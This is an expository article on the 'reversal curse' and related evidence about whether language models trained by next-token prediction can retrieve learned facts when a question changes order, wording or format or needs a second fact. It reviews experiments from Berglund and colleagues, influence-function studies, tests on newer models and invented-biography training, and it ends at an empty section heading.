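# Does next-token prediction tie learned facts to their training context? The reversal curse and related evidence

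## What it means for a fact to be tied to the context in which it was learned

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. The models behind today's chatbots and coding agents learn most of their facts by predicting what comes next at each point in an enormous body of writing. If a model completes "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima", it does so because training on sentences about Peru changed its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output.

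Knowledge learned by next-token prediction may be narrower than it looks. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" could not produce A when given B, a failure now known by the paper's name. Later work found other failures when the wording or format of a question changes, or when a question combines two facts. These findings raise the question of how far a fact learned by prediction stays tied to its training context, meaning the order, wording, surrounding text and format in which it appeared during training.

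### Next-token prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, which correspond roughly to words, according to Chang and Bergen's (2023) survey *Language Model Behavior*. Some words are split into several tokens, so "preposterous" may become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". If each word and the full stop in "The capital of Peru is Lima." count as one token, training on the sentence involves six predictions.

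| Text so far | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| The | capital |
| The capital | of |
| The capital of | Peru |
| The capital of Peru | is |
| The capital of Peru is | Lima |
| The capital of Peru is Lima | . |

In each row the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that went to the tokens in the right-hand column. Writing p(Lima | The capital of Peru is) for the probability of "Lima" given the text before it, the loss for a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ is

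L = − [ log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses this definition and divides by the number of predicted tokens, which turns the sum into an average. If a model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5 in the fifth row, that row adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. Gradient descent trains the model by shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, then repeating this on more text. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a low loss means that the model gives the whole sentence a high probability. The model computes that probability from left to right, which is only one of the possible orders.

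In two of the six rows, the model has to produce one of the fact's entities. In the third, it has to produce "Peru" after "The capital of". Any country could follow, so the best a model can do is match how often each one does. Zhang and Chen point out that the preceding text leaves the next token open in this way in much of language-model training. In the fifth row, the preceding text determines the answer, and training there strengthens the step from Peru, the source of the fact, to Lima, its target. No row requires "Peru" after text that already contains "Lima", so the sentence doesn't directly train the backward step. Some ability to take that step might still arise, because the same weights serve both directions, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

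Models usually go through this process twice, first in pretraining on a very large corpus and then in finetuning on a smaller set of texts. Most experimenters insert the facts they want to study during finetuning.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The prompt is the text that someone gives a model when using it. If the prompt contains "The capital of Peru is Lima", the fact is in context, and the model can use that sentence directly. If the prompt contains only a question, the fact has to come from the weights, which stay fixed during use.

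O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared facts learned in training with facts given in the prompt. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and asked it questions about them without restating the facts. They also put the same questions to the original model, which had never trained on these facts, with and without the relevant fact in its prompt. Under a generous marking scheme, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact and 91% with it. These two figures are the floor and ceiling for judging how well a model can use a fact in its weights.

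The reversal curse in OpenAI's GPT-3 models can't be explained by a general inability to reverse a sentence. When Berglund and colleagues put a name and a description into the prompt in one order, the models restated them in the other order in at least 96% of cases at every size. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, treat reversal in the prompt as a separate problem. They add that letting a model write out its reasoning helps it use evidence it already has, but does not guarantee that it will retrieve a missing fact from its weights.

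### Four ways a question can depart from the training text

Suppose a model has trained on only one sentence about Peru's capital, "The capital of Peru is Lima." A later prompt can differ from that sentence in order, wording or format, or it can require a second fact.

| What changes | Later prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Lima is the capital of | Peru |
| Wording | Peru's capital is | Lima |
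| Format | - Capital of Peru: | Lima |
| A second fact is needed | The capital of the country where Mario Vargas Llosa was born is | Lima |

Wording and format are hard to separate, and small changes in either can matter. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) opens with a model that completes "The capital of X is" correctly but fails on the list entry "- Capital of X:". A multiple-choice question is a larger change of format, because the prompt contains the right answer alongside wrong ones.

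The last row of the table tests whether a model can combine facts as well as retrieve them. In Zhang and Chen's example, a model has learned that the mother of a is b and that the birthplace of b is c. To give the birthplace of a's mother, the model needs b, which the question doesn't name. An unstated middle entity like b is called a bridge entity; in the table it is Peru. The second fact can also be ordinary background knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues ask whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Answering requires the new fact about the metal and the background fact that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold. A wrong answer may mean that one of the facts was not available, or that both were available but the model failed to combine them.

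Some questions fall between these kinds. Answering "How should solid Zorvathine be made liquid?" requires no second fact, but repeating the training sentence does not tell anyone what to do.

### A strict claim and a weak claim

The idea that training ties a fact to its context has a strict version and a weaker one. The strict version claims that a model can retrieve a fact only in its training context. If a model reliably retrieves facts after one kind of change to that context, the claim is false in general, but it might still hold for other kinds of change. Order, wording, format and combination therefore each need their own test. *The Factorization Curse*, a paper on the order in which models predict tokens, comes close to the strict claim when its abstract calls reliable retrieval "an inherent failure of the next-token prediction objective". That sentence also names the training objective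 as the cause, while the strict claim doesn't specify one.

The weak claim is that retrieval gets worse as a question departs further from the training context. Testing this requires a measure of distance, and Jang and colleagues built one for requests that keep the trained direction. They fixed sixteen request forms in advance and counted how many of the training line's final words each form repeated just before the answer. Models trained only on plain statements answered correctly 2% of the time with one such word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Accuracy therefore fell gradually as the overlap shrank, as the weak claim predicts. The results also count against the strict claim as far as wording goes, because a request that shares three final words with the training line is a different text and still works more often than not.

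Neither claim can be tested with a fact like the capital of Peru. Pretraining corpora state it in both orders and in many phrasings, so a model that answers a question about it correctly may be drawing on a similarly worded sentence. Berglund and colleagues note that such repetition can mask the reversal curse. Researchers therefore invent people, countries and metals so that they can control every sentence in which the new facts appear.

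### When reversal is a fair test

A forward question gives the source and has the target as its answer, and a reverse question swaps the two. Unlike a difference in wording, this difference has no degrees. The reverse question involves the same two entities as the training sentence and requires no further fact about them. The forward question serves as a control. If a model answers it correctly, the fact is in the weights in some form, so failure on the reverse question cannot mean that training left no trace. The model may still have learned the fact only weakly, a possibility that Jang and colleagues raise about failures on a new format, but high forward accuracy makes this less plausible.

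The test is fair only if the reverse statement follows from the forward one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse (2023)* defines the curse in general terms. A model handles statements of the form aRb, where R is a relation between a and b, but has trouble with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The inverse of "parent of" is "child of", and "friend of" is its own inverse. Jeon and colleagues stress that swapping the words on either side of "is" does not in general produce an inverse. "John is tall" implies nothing about who "tall" is, so a model that fails to complete "Tall is" with "John" has made no mistake.

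If A is the father of B, then B is A's child, but B is A's son only if B is male. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building artificial families in which "father" always pairs with "son". They also train their models on many other families with both the "father" and "son" statements present, so the models can learn how the two words correspond.

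Their design separates the meaning of the inverse relation from the order of recall. After training on "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" uses the inverse word but is still a forward question, because it supplies A and requires B, in the order of the training sentence. "Who is the father of B?" is a reverse question, even though it repeats the trained word. A model that answers the first question but fails the second handles the inverse relation correctly but cannot recall the fact against the trained order.

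The answer must also be unique. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning (2023)* assumes in its definition that A and B are distinct and that each identifies the other. Facts about real people often don't meet this condition. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, expecting Tom Cruise. Because a parent may have several children, they asked each such question ten times and accepted one correct reply. An early version of their abstract described Olaf Scholz as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", but a commenter on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected that the ninth chancellor is Friedrich Ebert if the count starts in 1871. Invented descriptions, each written to fit one person, avoid both problems.

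Some linguists doubt that models should reverse sentences at all. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules (2025)* argues that natural-language statements are rarely symmetric. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" and its reversal mean very different things. This is a good objection to the slogan "A is B implies B is A", but it applies much less to a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". As another Language Log reader remarked, the definite article there signals identity, not membership in a group.

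Berglund and colleagues also make a statistical argument. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a corpus that contains a statement in one order is more likely to contain it in the other. A good predictor of text should therefore raise the probability of the reversed sentence. They concede that a model learns to predict what people write, which may differ from what is true, and that it could in principle have inferred "B is A" without ever producing it. This is one reason to look at the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

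### How experiments score an answer

Exact match is the simplest measure. The model generates an answer, typically at temperature zero, where it always outputs its most probable token, and the answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one. Berglund and colleagues use this measure on prompts whose phrasing did not appear in training. Their test sets contain 30 names each, so a model that outputs one of those names at random scores about 3.3%. Exact match is stricter for descriptions than for names, because a description can be phrased in many acceptable ways. Comparing forward questions answered with a description to reverse questions answered with a name can therefore mislead, so it helps to train some facts in each order.

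Looser scoring can give credit for stating a fact without applying it. O'Neill and colleagues score every answer by both a lenient and a strict standard. For the question about the vessel of liquid nitrogen, "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes the lenient standard because it states the relevant fact, but fails the strict one because it leaves out what happens to the vessel. A wide gap between the two scores indicates that a model can recite a fact but cannot use it.

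Both kinds of score discard information. Exact match would stay at zero even if training raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand. Berglund and colleagues therefore compare the log probability of the right name, after its description, with that of a random name from the same training set. The random name should come from that set because finetuning can make all the names in it more likely. If the right name is no more likely than the random one, the model shows no sign of a link from that description to that person. In a related measure, Jang and colleagues check whether the right capital ranks first among 2,000 candidates, where chance is 0.05%.

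A model can fail every question about a fact and still give a sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it did before learning it. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts in succession, after which it failed every question about some of the earlier ones. For the median such fact, the sentence stating it kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact. Because the measurement used a sentence stating the fact, it shows that a trace survives, but not that any new question can elicit the fact.

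Multiple-choice accuracy tests recognition. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) give the model four options, so chance is 25%. They draw the options at random from people or descriptions in the same part of the training data, so that a model cannot succeed by picking the only familiar one. They also ask the same questions without options and score the replies by how many words of the correct answer they contain. A model can do well with options and badly without them, because with options both halves of the fact are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to produce the missing one. Scores near 25% call for caution, because guessing on thirty questions typically gives a score about eight points above or below that.

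## The 2023 experiments that named the reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues tested reversal in three ways. They finetuned models on facts about invented celebrities, finetuned others on instructions for answering questions, and asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. The two finetuning experiments are better evidence because the researchers controlled every sentence that stated the new facts, so they knew the order in which each fact was presented.

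### Invented celebrities

GPT-4 wrote pairs of names and descriptions, such as "Uriah Hawthorne" and "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'". The researchers randomly divided the pairs into three subsets of thirty. Every training sentence put the name before the description in the name-first subset and after it in the description-first subset. The remaining thirty pairs appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The test questions didn't cover these pairs, which were included so that models could learn by example that a fact stated in one order can also be stated in the other.

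Each name-first or description-first fact had thirty paraphrases, all in the same order as the original sentence, and each both-orders fact had thirty in each order, for a total of 3,600 short documents. Berglund and colleagues finetuned four sizes of GPT-3 on these documents, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (individual weights). They tested each name-first and description-first fact with ten new phrasings in each direction.

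| Training facts | GPT-3 size | Forward accuracy | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 name-first | 175 billion | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 30 description-first | 175 billion | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 name-first | 350 million | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| 100 description-first | 350 million | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The lower two rows come from a single run on a larger dataset, with a hundred paraphrases per fact and 40,000 documents in all.

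Exact match is stricter for descriptions than for names, so the fairest comparison is between scores for the same kind of answer. When the answer was a name, the largest model scored 96.7% if training had put the description first and 0.0% if training had put the name first. When the answer was a description, it scored 50.0% if training had put the name first and 0.1% if training had put the description first.

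### Why the probability test matters more than the zero

A model could score zero on the reverse questions while still holding some backward link. A reverse question about a name-first fact gives a description and requires a name. The same finetuning had taught the model sixty other facts in sentences where a name follows a description, so those names were familiar as answers to this kind of prompt, and the right name was not among them. A model that always picked a familiar answer would score exactly zero, below the 3.3% expected from random guessing among the name-first names. Berglund and colleagues compare the result to random output of names from the description-first subset.

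The probability test avoids this problem by comparing the right name with a random one from the finetuning set. For each name-first fact, the researchers averaged each name's log probability over ten prompts containing the description. A habit of giving familiar answers would lower the probabilities of all the unfamiliar names together, but even a weak link from the description to the right name should make that name more probable than the others. The random names can't have been mostly familiar ones, since those would have scored far above the right names.

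The researchers made twelve comparisons, three for each model size, and the right name was slightly less likely than the wrong one in eleven of them. Neither of their two statistical tests found a significant difference in any of the twelve. In one run of the largest model, the right name had an average log probability of −10.47 and the wrong name −10.28, which correspond to chances of roughly one in 35,000 and one in 29,000. The runs share the same thirty facts, so the twelve results aren't independent, but they show no sign of a small positive effect that a larger sample might have confirmed.

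This result also answers an objection that one reader raised when Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the paper's introduction on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI research. The reader argued that the models might be behaving correctly. If twenty thousand people say that A is B and nobody says that B is A, a good predictor should infer that people avoid the reversed sentence. Thirty paraphrases of a fact, all in one order, do look like evidence of this. But the test prompt already contains the first half of the reversed sentence, so how often people write such sentences no longer matters. The model only has to predict which name comes next, and the right one is still the best guess.

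To remove all rival names, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-7b, an open model from Meta, on thirty versions of a single fact about Daphne Barrington. The model gave her name about the same probability after unrelated descriptions as after her own. But they used prompt tuning, which trains a short string of artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the result doesn't show what happens to a fact held in the weights.

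Competing answers can hide a backward link that a model has learned, and having too few of them can make it look as if the model has learned one when it hasn't. One blog post reported that GPT-3.5, finetuned on a made-up fact about Tom Cruise, could produce his name from the invented description. Berglund and colleagues replied that training on only one name may have made the model more likely to output "Tom Cruise" after any prompt. Unless the test compares the right description with a wrong one, it can't distinguish this effect from a learned backward link.

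These results do not rule out a link that appears only when the prompt gives more help. Lin and colleagues later found that models trained on this dataset could answer some multiple-choice questions about it.

### Attempts to make reversal work

Berglund and colleagues were trying to establish a negative result, so they looked for any setting in which reversal would appear. They tried twenty combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many documents go into one step) on the smallest GPT-3, and twelve on Llama-7b. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all of them. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on the probability test. The larger dataset and the facts shown in both orders did not help either, nor did the thirty paraphrases, although the same group had earlier found that paraphrases help models generalise from statements of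 fact.

Training on facts stated in both orders was the least conclusive of these attempts, because thirty examples, or a hundred in the larger run, are not many from which to learn a general rule. But pretraining had already included many facts in both orders, and that hadn't produced reversal either.

Several readers on LessWrong asked why the list did not include an obvious remedy, training on reversed text. Berglund and colleagues replied that they expected it to work but that it would not answer their question, which was whether a model can infer the backward direction without training on any document in which B comes before A.

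### Instructions in reverse order

For the finetuning experiment with instructions, Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". In one dataset, they turned each pair into an instruction with the question first, as in "Answer this question with this answer". In the other, they put the answer first, as in "Answer with this answer when you see this question". Both versions require the same behaviour, and the experiment doesn't depend on the word "is" or on any symmetrical relation.

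For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so the models could learn how an instruction relates to what they should do. The remaining 100 pairs appeared in training only as instructions, and the test prompted the models with just the questions from these pairs. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered more than 80% correctly when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% when it had put the answer first. Longer training did not improve accuracy in the answer-first condition, which fluctuated between 0 and 7%.

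Seven per cent is still more than random choice among the trained answers would give. The researchers attribute this to the answers fitting the type of question asked. For example, a model that responds to a question about a favourite book with some book title from its training data will occasionally be right.

This experiment counts against the view that the models failed only because some sentences with "is" can't be reversed. A reader who sees "Answer with X when you see Y" knows to answer X on seeing Y, regardless of the grammar of "is". The experiment is weaker than the celebrity experiment in one respect, because the researchers scored it only by exact match. The models had trained on a thousand answers that directly followed questions, so a tendency to give familiar answers could have lowered the score here too.

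### Does the effect depend on finetuning?

Finetuning on a few thousand sentences at the end of training does not closely reproduce pretraining. One LessWrong reader argued that finetuning must both teach the model who Daphne Barrington is and override what it learned in pretraining, that the name belongs to nobody in particular. The reader predicted that if the same facts were part of pretraining, the order in which a fact is stated would matter less, or not at all, for strong models.

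The forward scores weaken part of this argument because they show that finetuning overcame any resistance left by pretraining, though only in one direction. Berglund and colleagues also expected pretraining to give the same result. Their paper cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on invented data and found that the models completely failed to reverse the facts they had learned.

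Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) provided further evidence on pretraining, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers estimated how a model's output would change if its training data had contained one more text. Retraining a large model for every candidate text would take far too much computation, so they approximated the change using the model that had already been trained.

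The idea is to give the extra text, z, a tiny weight in the training loss and work out how the finished model's weights would shift in response. That shift then determines how much some quantity of interest, f, would change. Here f is the log probability of a particular completion after a particular prompt. The estimate is

influence of z on f = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, L(z, θ) is the loss on the extra text z, and ∇ denotes a gradient, a list of how strongly each weight affects a quantity. The rightmost term gives the change in weights that would make z more probable. The middle term reduces that change in directions that would disturb the model's predictions on its other training text. G measures how sensitive those predictions are to each direction, and λI is a small addition that keeps the calculation stable. The leftmost term converts the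 reduced change in weights into a change in f. A text has high influence if learning it would also make the completion more likely.

Grosse and colleagues noticed the effect of order while looking for the training texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". In the top texts, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. To test whether order mattered, they wrote texts about invented things. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Another was about a substance called gleem, composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

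Texts that put the information in the same order as the query had high influence, even when the wording differed. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and putting Pfaff's name first reduced it sharply, though not to zero. When the researchers deleted the words about the presidency from the name-first text, its influence stayed the same. The remaining influence therefore came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" itself, because training on that string makes it slightly more likely in any context. The information about who was president contributed essentially nothing to the reverse completion.

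The same happened with translation. For a prompt that required English-to-Mandarin translation, the most influential texts were mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin versions. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first in these texts reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. The example they print shows a smaller fall, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a text containing only the Mandarin scored 0.020, so little of the remaining 0.030 can have come from the pairing.

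This evidence has different weaknesses from the finetuning experiments. No model was trained on the Astrobia texts. The calculation covers small changes around a finished model's weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that it may miss learning that involves larger reorganisation. It also covers only the weights in the multilayer perceptron layers. A model might still learn to generalise across word order over a long training run. But the method gives the same result as the celebrity experiment without using finetuning or a set of rival answers, the two features of that experiment most open to doubt.

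### Real celebrities and their parents

The best-known demonstration of the reversal curse is also the hardest to interpret. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity in 33% of cases. That figure counts an answer as correct if at least one of ten replies was right. A chart in the same paper shows 28% for GPT-4, probably because it averages over the replies.

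The two headline percentages cover different sets of parent-child pairs. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the child only when it had already named the parent, so on those pairs the comparison is 100% against 33%. This selection favours the forward direction. If the researchers had instead started with parents whose children GPT-4 could name, the reverse score would have been 100% by construction.

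Refusals could account for some of the failures. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and Berglund and colleagues had instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models, which had not been trained to withhold such information. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

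The larger problem is that the researchers did not know which sentences GPT-4 had trained on. They supposed that its data contained fewer sentences that named the parent first, which would make this a real-world case of the reversal curse. But people write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. A question that starts from a rarely mentioned name may be hard whatever the order of the training sentences, because the model has had little chance to learn about that name. Some readers added that a name like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could refer to several people, while "Tom Cruise" almost always means the actor. Berglund and colleagues conceded that the Cruise example was badly chosen, since texts refer to his mother by different names.

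He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, measured how much the frequency of names matters. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and counted how often each name occurred in an 11-terabyte corpus called Dolma. They chose relations such as marriage, where swapping the names doesn't change the meaning. They asked the 32-billion-parameter model yes-or-no questions, such as whether one person is married to another, with the names in either order.

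| Mentions of the less common name | Yes, common name first | Yes, less common name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

The more common name in each couple had at least 100,000 mentions. The gap narrowed as the other name became more common, and disappeared when both names passed 100,000. Siblings showed the same pattern. Neighbouring places showed much smaller differences, many of them not statistically significant.

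So a difference in fame is enough to predict a large directional gap, but that doesn't make fame a complete alternative to the reversal curse. He and colleagues suggest that writers tend to put well-known names first, which would mean that models also get less training in the rare direction. Their data can't separate the two explanations because they counted names without recording their order within sentences. Their questions also contain both names and test whether a model recognises a fact, while the celebrity questions require it to produce one.

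An anecdote from the LessWrong discussion suggests that the order in which names appear in the text matters, rather than fame. A reader asked ChatGPT what work had won the physicist Edward Witten the Fields Medal in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal in 1990, it included Witten in its answer. ChatGPT failed on the question that began with the famous name. This was a single exchange, but it shows that a better real-world test would need facts for which the famous entity usually comes second in the text.

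### Backward recall in people

People also find backward recall harder than forward recall. Few can recite the alphabet backward as fast as forward, and Berglund and colleagues cite five psychological studies that found this difference. In one, Li and Lewandowsky found in 1995 that changing the visual and spatial layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, and they argued that the two directions depend on different mechanisms. Berglund and colleagues also cite work indicating that other primates often fail to transfer what they have learned in one temporal order to the other.

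The resemblance is limited. Reciting a list backward means reproducing a whole sequence in reverse, while answering a reverse question means going from one half of a fact to the other. People are also only slower or less accurate backward, whereas the finetuned models showed no backward knowledge. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as severe.

In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the Berglund team suggested, as a highly speculative idea, that people might also learn in one direction only, as language models do, but rehearse a fact both ways while memorising it. A learner of Spanish, for example, might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". People would then be training themselves on both orders without noticing.

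The discussion also produced a design for a proper human test, in which one group would be asked who Tom Cruise's mother is and a different group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The groups need to be separate because a person who has just answered one question has the answer to the other in mind, which is much like putting the fact in a model's prompt. Some readers thought that people, like models, would do worse when starting from the parent. Another expected the opposite, because many people would recognise the mother's name but could not produce it themselves.

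### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 1,573 celebrity pairs on a model from 2025 or 2026. The most famous example would no longer be informative. The paper contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", so a later model may have learned the reverse direction from the paper or from the many discussions of it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of real reverse questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a question direct if it asked for the entity that came later in the Wikipedia text, and reverse if it asked for the one that came earlier. For example, a direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and the reverse question would ask which band played its first show at that club. The models had no search tools,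 and each answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions correctly. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, so the gap shrank from about nine points to two. When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

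These scores cover only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. This requirement favours the direct questions, because their answer is the same entity that completes the passage. GPT-5 and the other leading models met the requirement for at least 95% of the facts, so the effect on GPT-5's scores can't be large.

A nine-point gap is far smaller than the one between 96.7% and zero, but this does not show that newer models have learned to reverse facts. Models also train on texts other than Wikipedia, which may well state the same facts in the other order. Popularity also had a larger effect than direction in these tests. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts from Wikipedia's most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from its least visited, even though it could reproduce all of them in their original passages. *Evaluating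 Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering (2025)* presents a benchmark with paired questions in both directions. Models were likewise more consistent across the two directions on general topics than on topics specific to one language, which the paper attributes to the greater coverage of general knowledge in pretraining data.

One LessWrong reader thought such coverage makes the whole problem unimportant, because if people cared who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, they would write about it and models would learn it in that order. Berglund and colleagues agreed that this holds for facts many people care about, but pointed to scientific research, where an important result may be too new or neglected for anyone to have restated it in the other order.

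Gains from written reasoning are also hard to interpret, because a model may reach the answer by forward search. A reader found in 2023 that GPT-4 could usually identify Pfeiffer's son if the prompt suggested listing celebrities and their mothers. With this method, the model names a candidate, recalls the candidate's mother and checks whether she matches, so it never has to recall the fact in reverse. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps models find facts they already hold, because it recovered a much larger share of the facts that a model could reproduce in their original passage than of those it could not. Forward search would produce the same pattern, since it also requires the fact to be in the weights.

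In the reading list *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 paper, still describes the reversal curse as "a fundamental limitation" of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts in the weights without the steps appearing in the prompt or in any written reasoning. Evans also warns that the 2023 papers studied weaker models. Testing a current model as strictly as Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 would require new facts in a known order, no written reasoning, and a comparison of the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one.

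## Invented biographies and the effect of varied wording

The 2023 finetuning experiments added new facts to models whose pretraining the researchers did not control. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew every sentence in which each fact had appeared. That paper covers forward questions, and their companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), adds reverse questions and questions that require a further step, such as whether someone was born in an even month.

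### How the biography experiments work

Each of the 100,000 invented people has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A biography has one sentence for each attribute, based on one of about fifty templates for that attribute. The paper's example begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and includes her childhood in Princeton and her job at Meta Platforms. In the basic dataset, every person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

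The researchers pretrained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, going through the set about 540 times. They then finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. Finetuning taught the model how to answer such questions but gave it no facts about the people in the test, so apart from lucky guesses, its right answers could come only from the biographies.

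### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

After pretraining, the model predicted the attributes in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Models with up to 682 million parameters, trained for as many as 1,350 passes, also failed. Finetuning had probably not erased the facts, because the 9.7% comes from a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones.

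Even this score overstates what the model could retrieve. Accuracy was 33% for birth dates, which always came immediately after the name, and poor for everything else. The average also includes work cities, which a model could get right 13.7% of the time by always answering "New York".

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and repeated the experiment.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
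|---|---|
| One, with the same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so with five biographies per person, each biography appeared about a fifth as often. The gains therefore came from variety, not extra repetition. Shuffling the same six sentences helped more than rewording them in a fixed order. Replacing pronouns with the full name in every sentence also helped. Giving each person a single biography with its sentences in random order did not help, probably because each person still had only one fixed text and the birth date no longer reliably followed the name.

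All five models had the same architecture and training objective. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a fact that is usable only within its training text or one that is usable in a question, depending on the data. For wording, the strict claim comes close to describing the model in the first row but is false of the one in the last. The 96.6% result does not show that the model could have answered in a format absent from its training, since it had been trained on these question forms for 50,000 other people.

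### Where the model stores an attribute

To find out why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a transformer computes at each token. Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict an attribute from the hidden state at a given point in the text.

They first froze the pretrained model and fed it a biography. They recorded the final layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. At each position, they trained a linear classifier to predict all the attributes, including those that appeared later in the text. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums, so it can do little computation of its own. They also allowed a small adjustment to the vectors that represent the input tokens. If the classifier can predict Anya's employer at the first position, where the model has processed her name but none of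 her attributes, then the model has linked the employer to the name.

In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time from the earlier positions and 99.5% of the time from the position just before the employer. To recall the employer, the model needed the sentences that had preceded it in training as well as the person's name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier predicted each of the six attributes with close to 100% accuracy from the first position.

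The loss allows both outcomes. The model learns to predict an attribute from all the text before it, and in a fixed biography the name is only one of several clues. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, there are more than 13 million combinations for 100,000 people. After two sentences, the date and city almost always identify the person, so the model can predict the university without using the name. A question that contains only the name then lacks the clues the model relies on. Shuffling the sentences makes those other clues unreliable, because the text before an attribute keeps changing while the name is always there.

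A further experiment shuffled the sentences but kept some of them in pairs, with the birth date always before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. The three pairs appeared in random order. A classifier could read the second attribute of a pair much more accurately once the text had given the first, even when the wording varied. Five biographies per person weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

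The second kind of probing gives the model only the person's name, between a start token and an end token, instead of a biography. A linear classifier then predicts all six attributes from the model's final state. Its accuracy closely tracked question accuracy across the training sets. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing, because the model might hold it in a form that a linear classifier can't read. But finetuning, which changes the model in different ways than a probe does, failed on the same training sets.

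### Variety in other people's biographies

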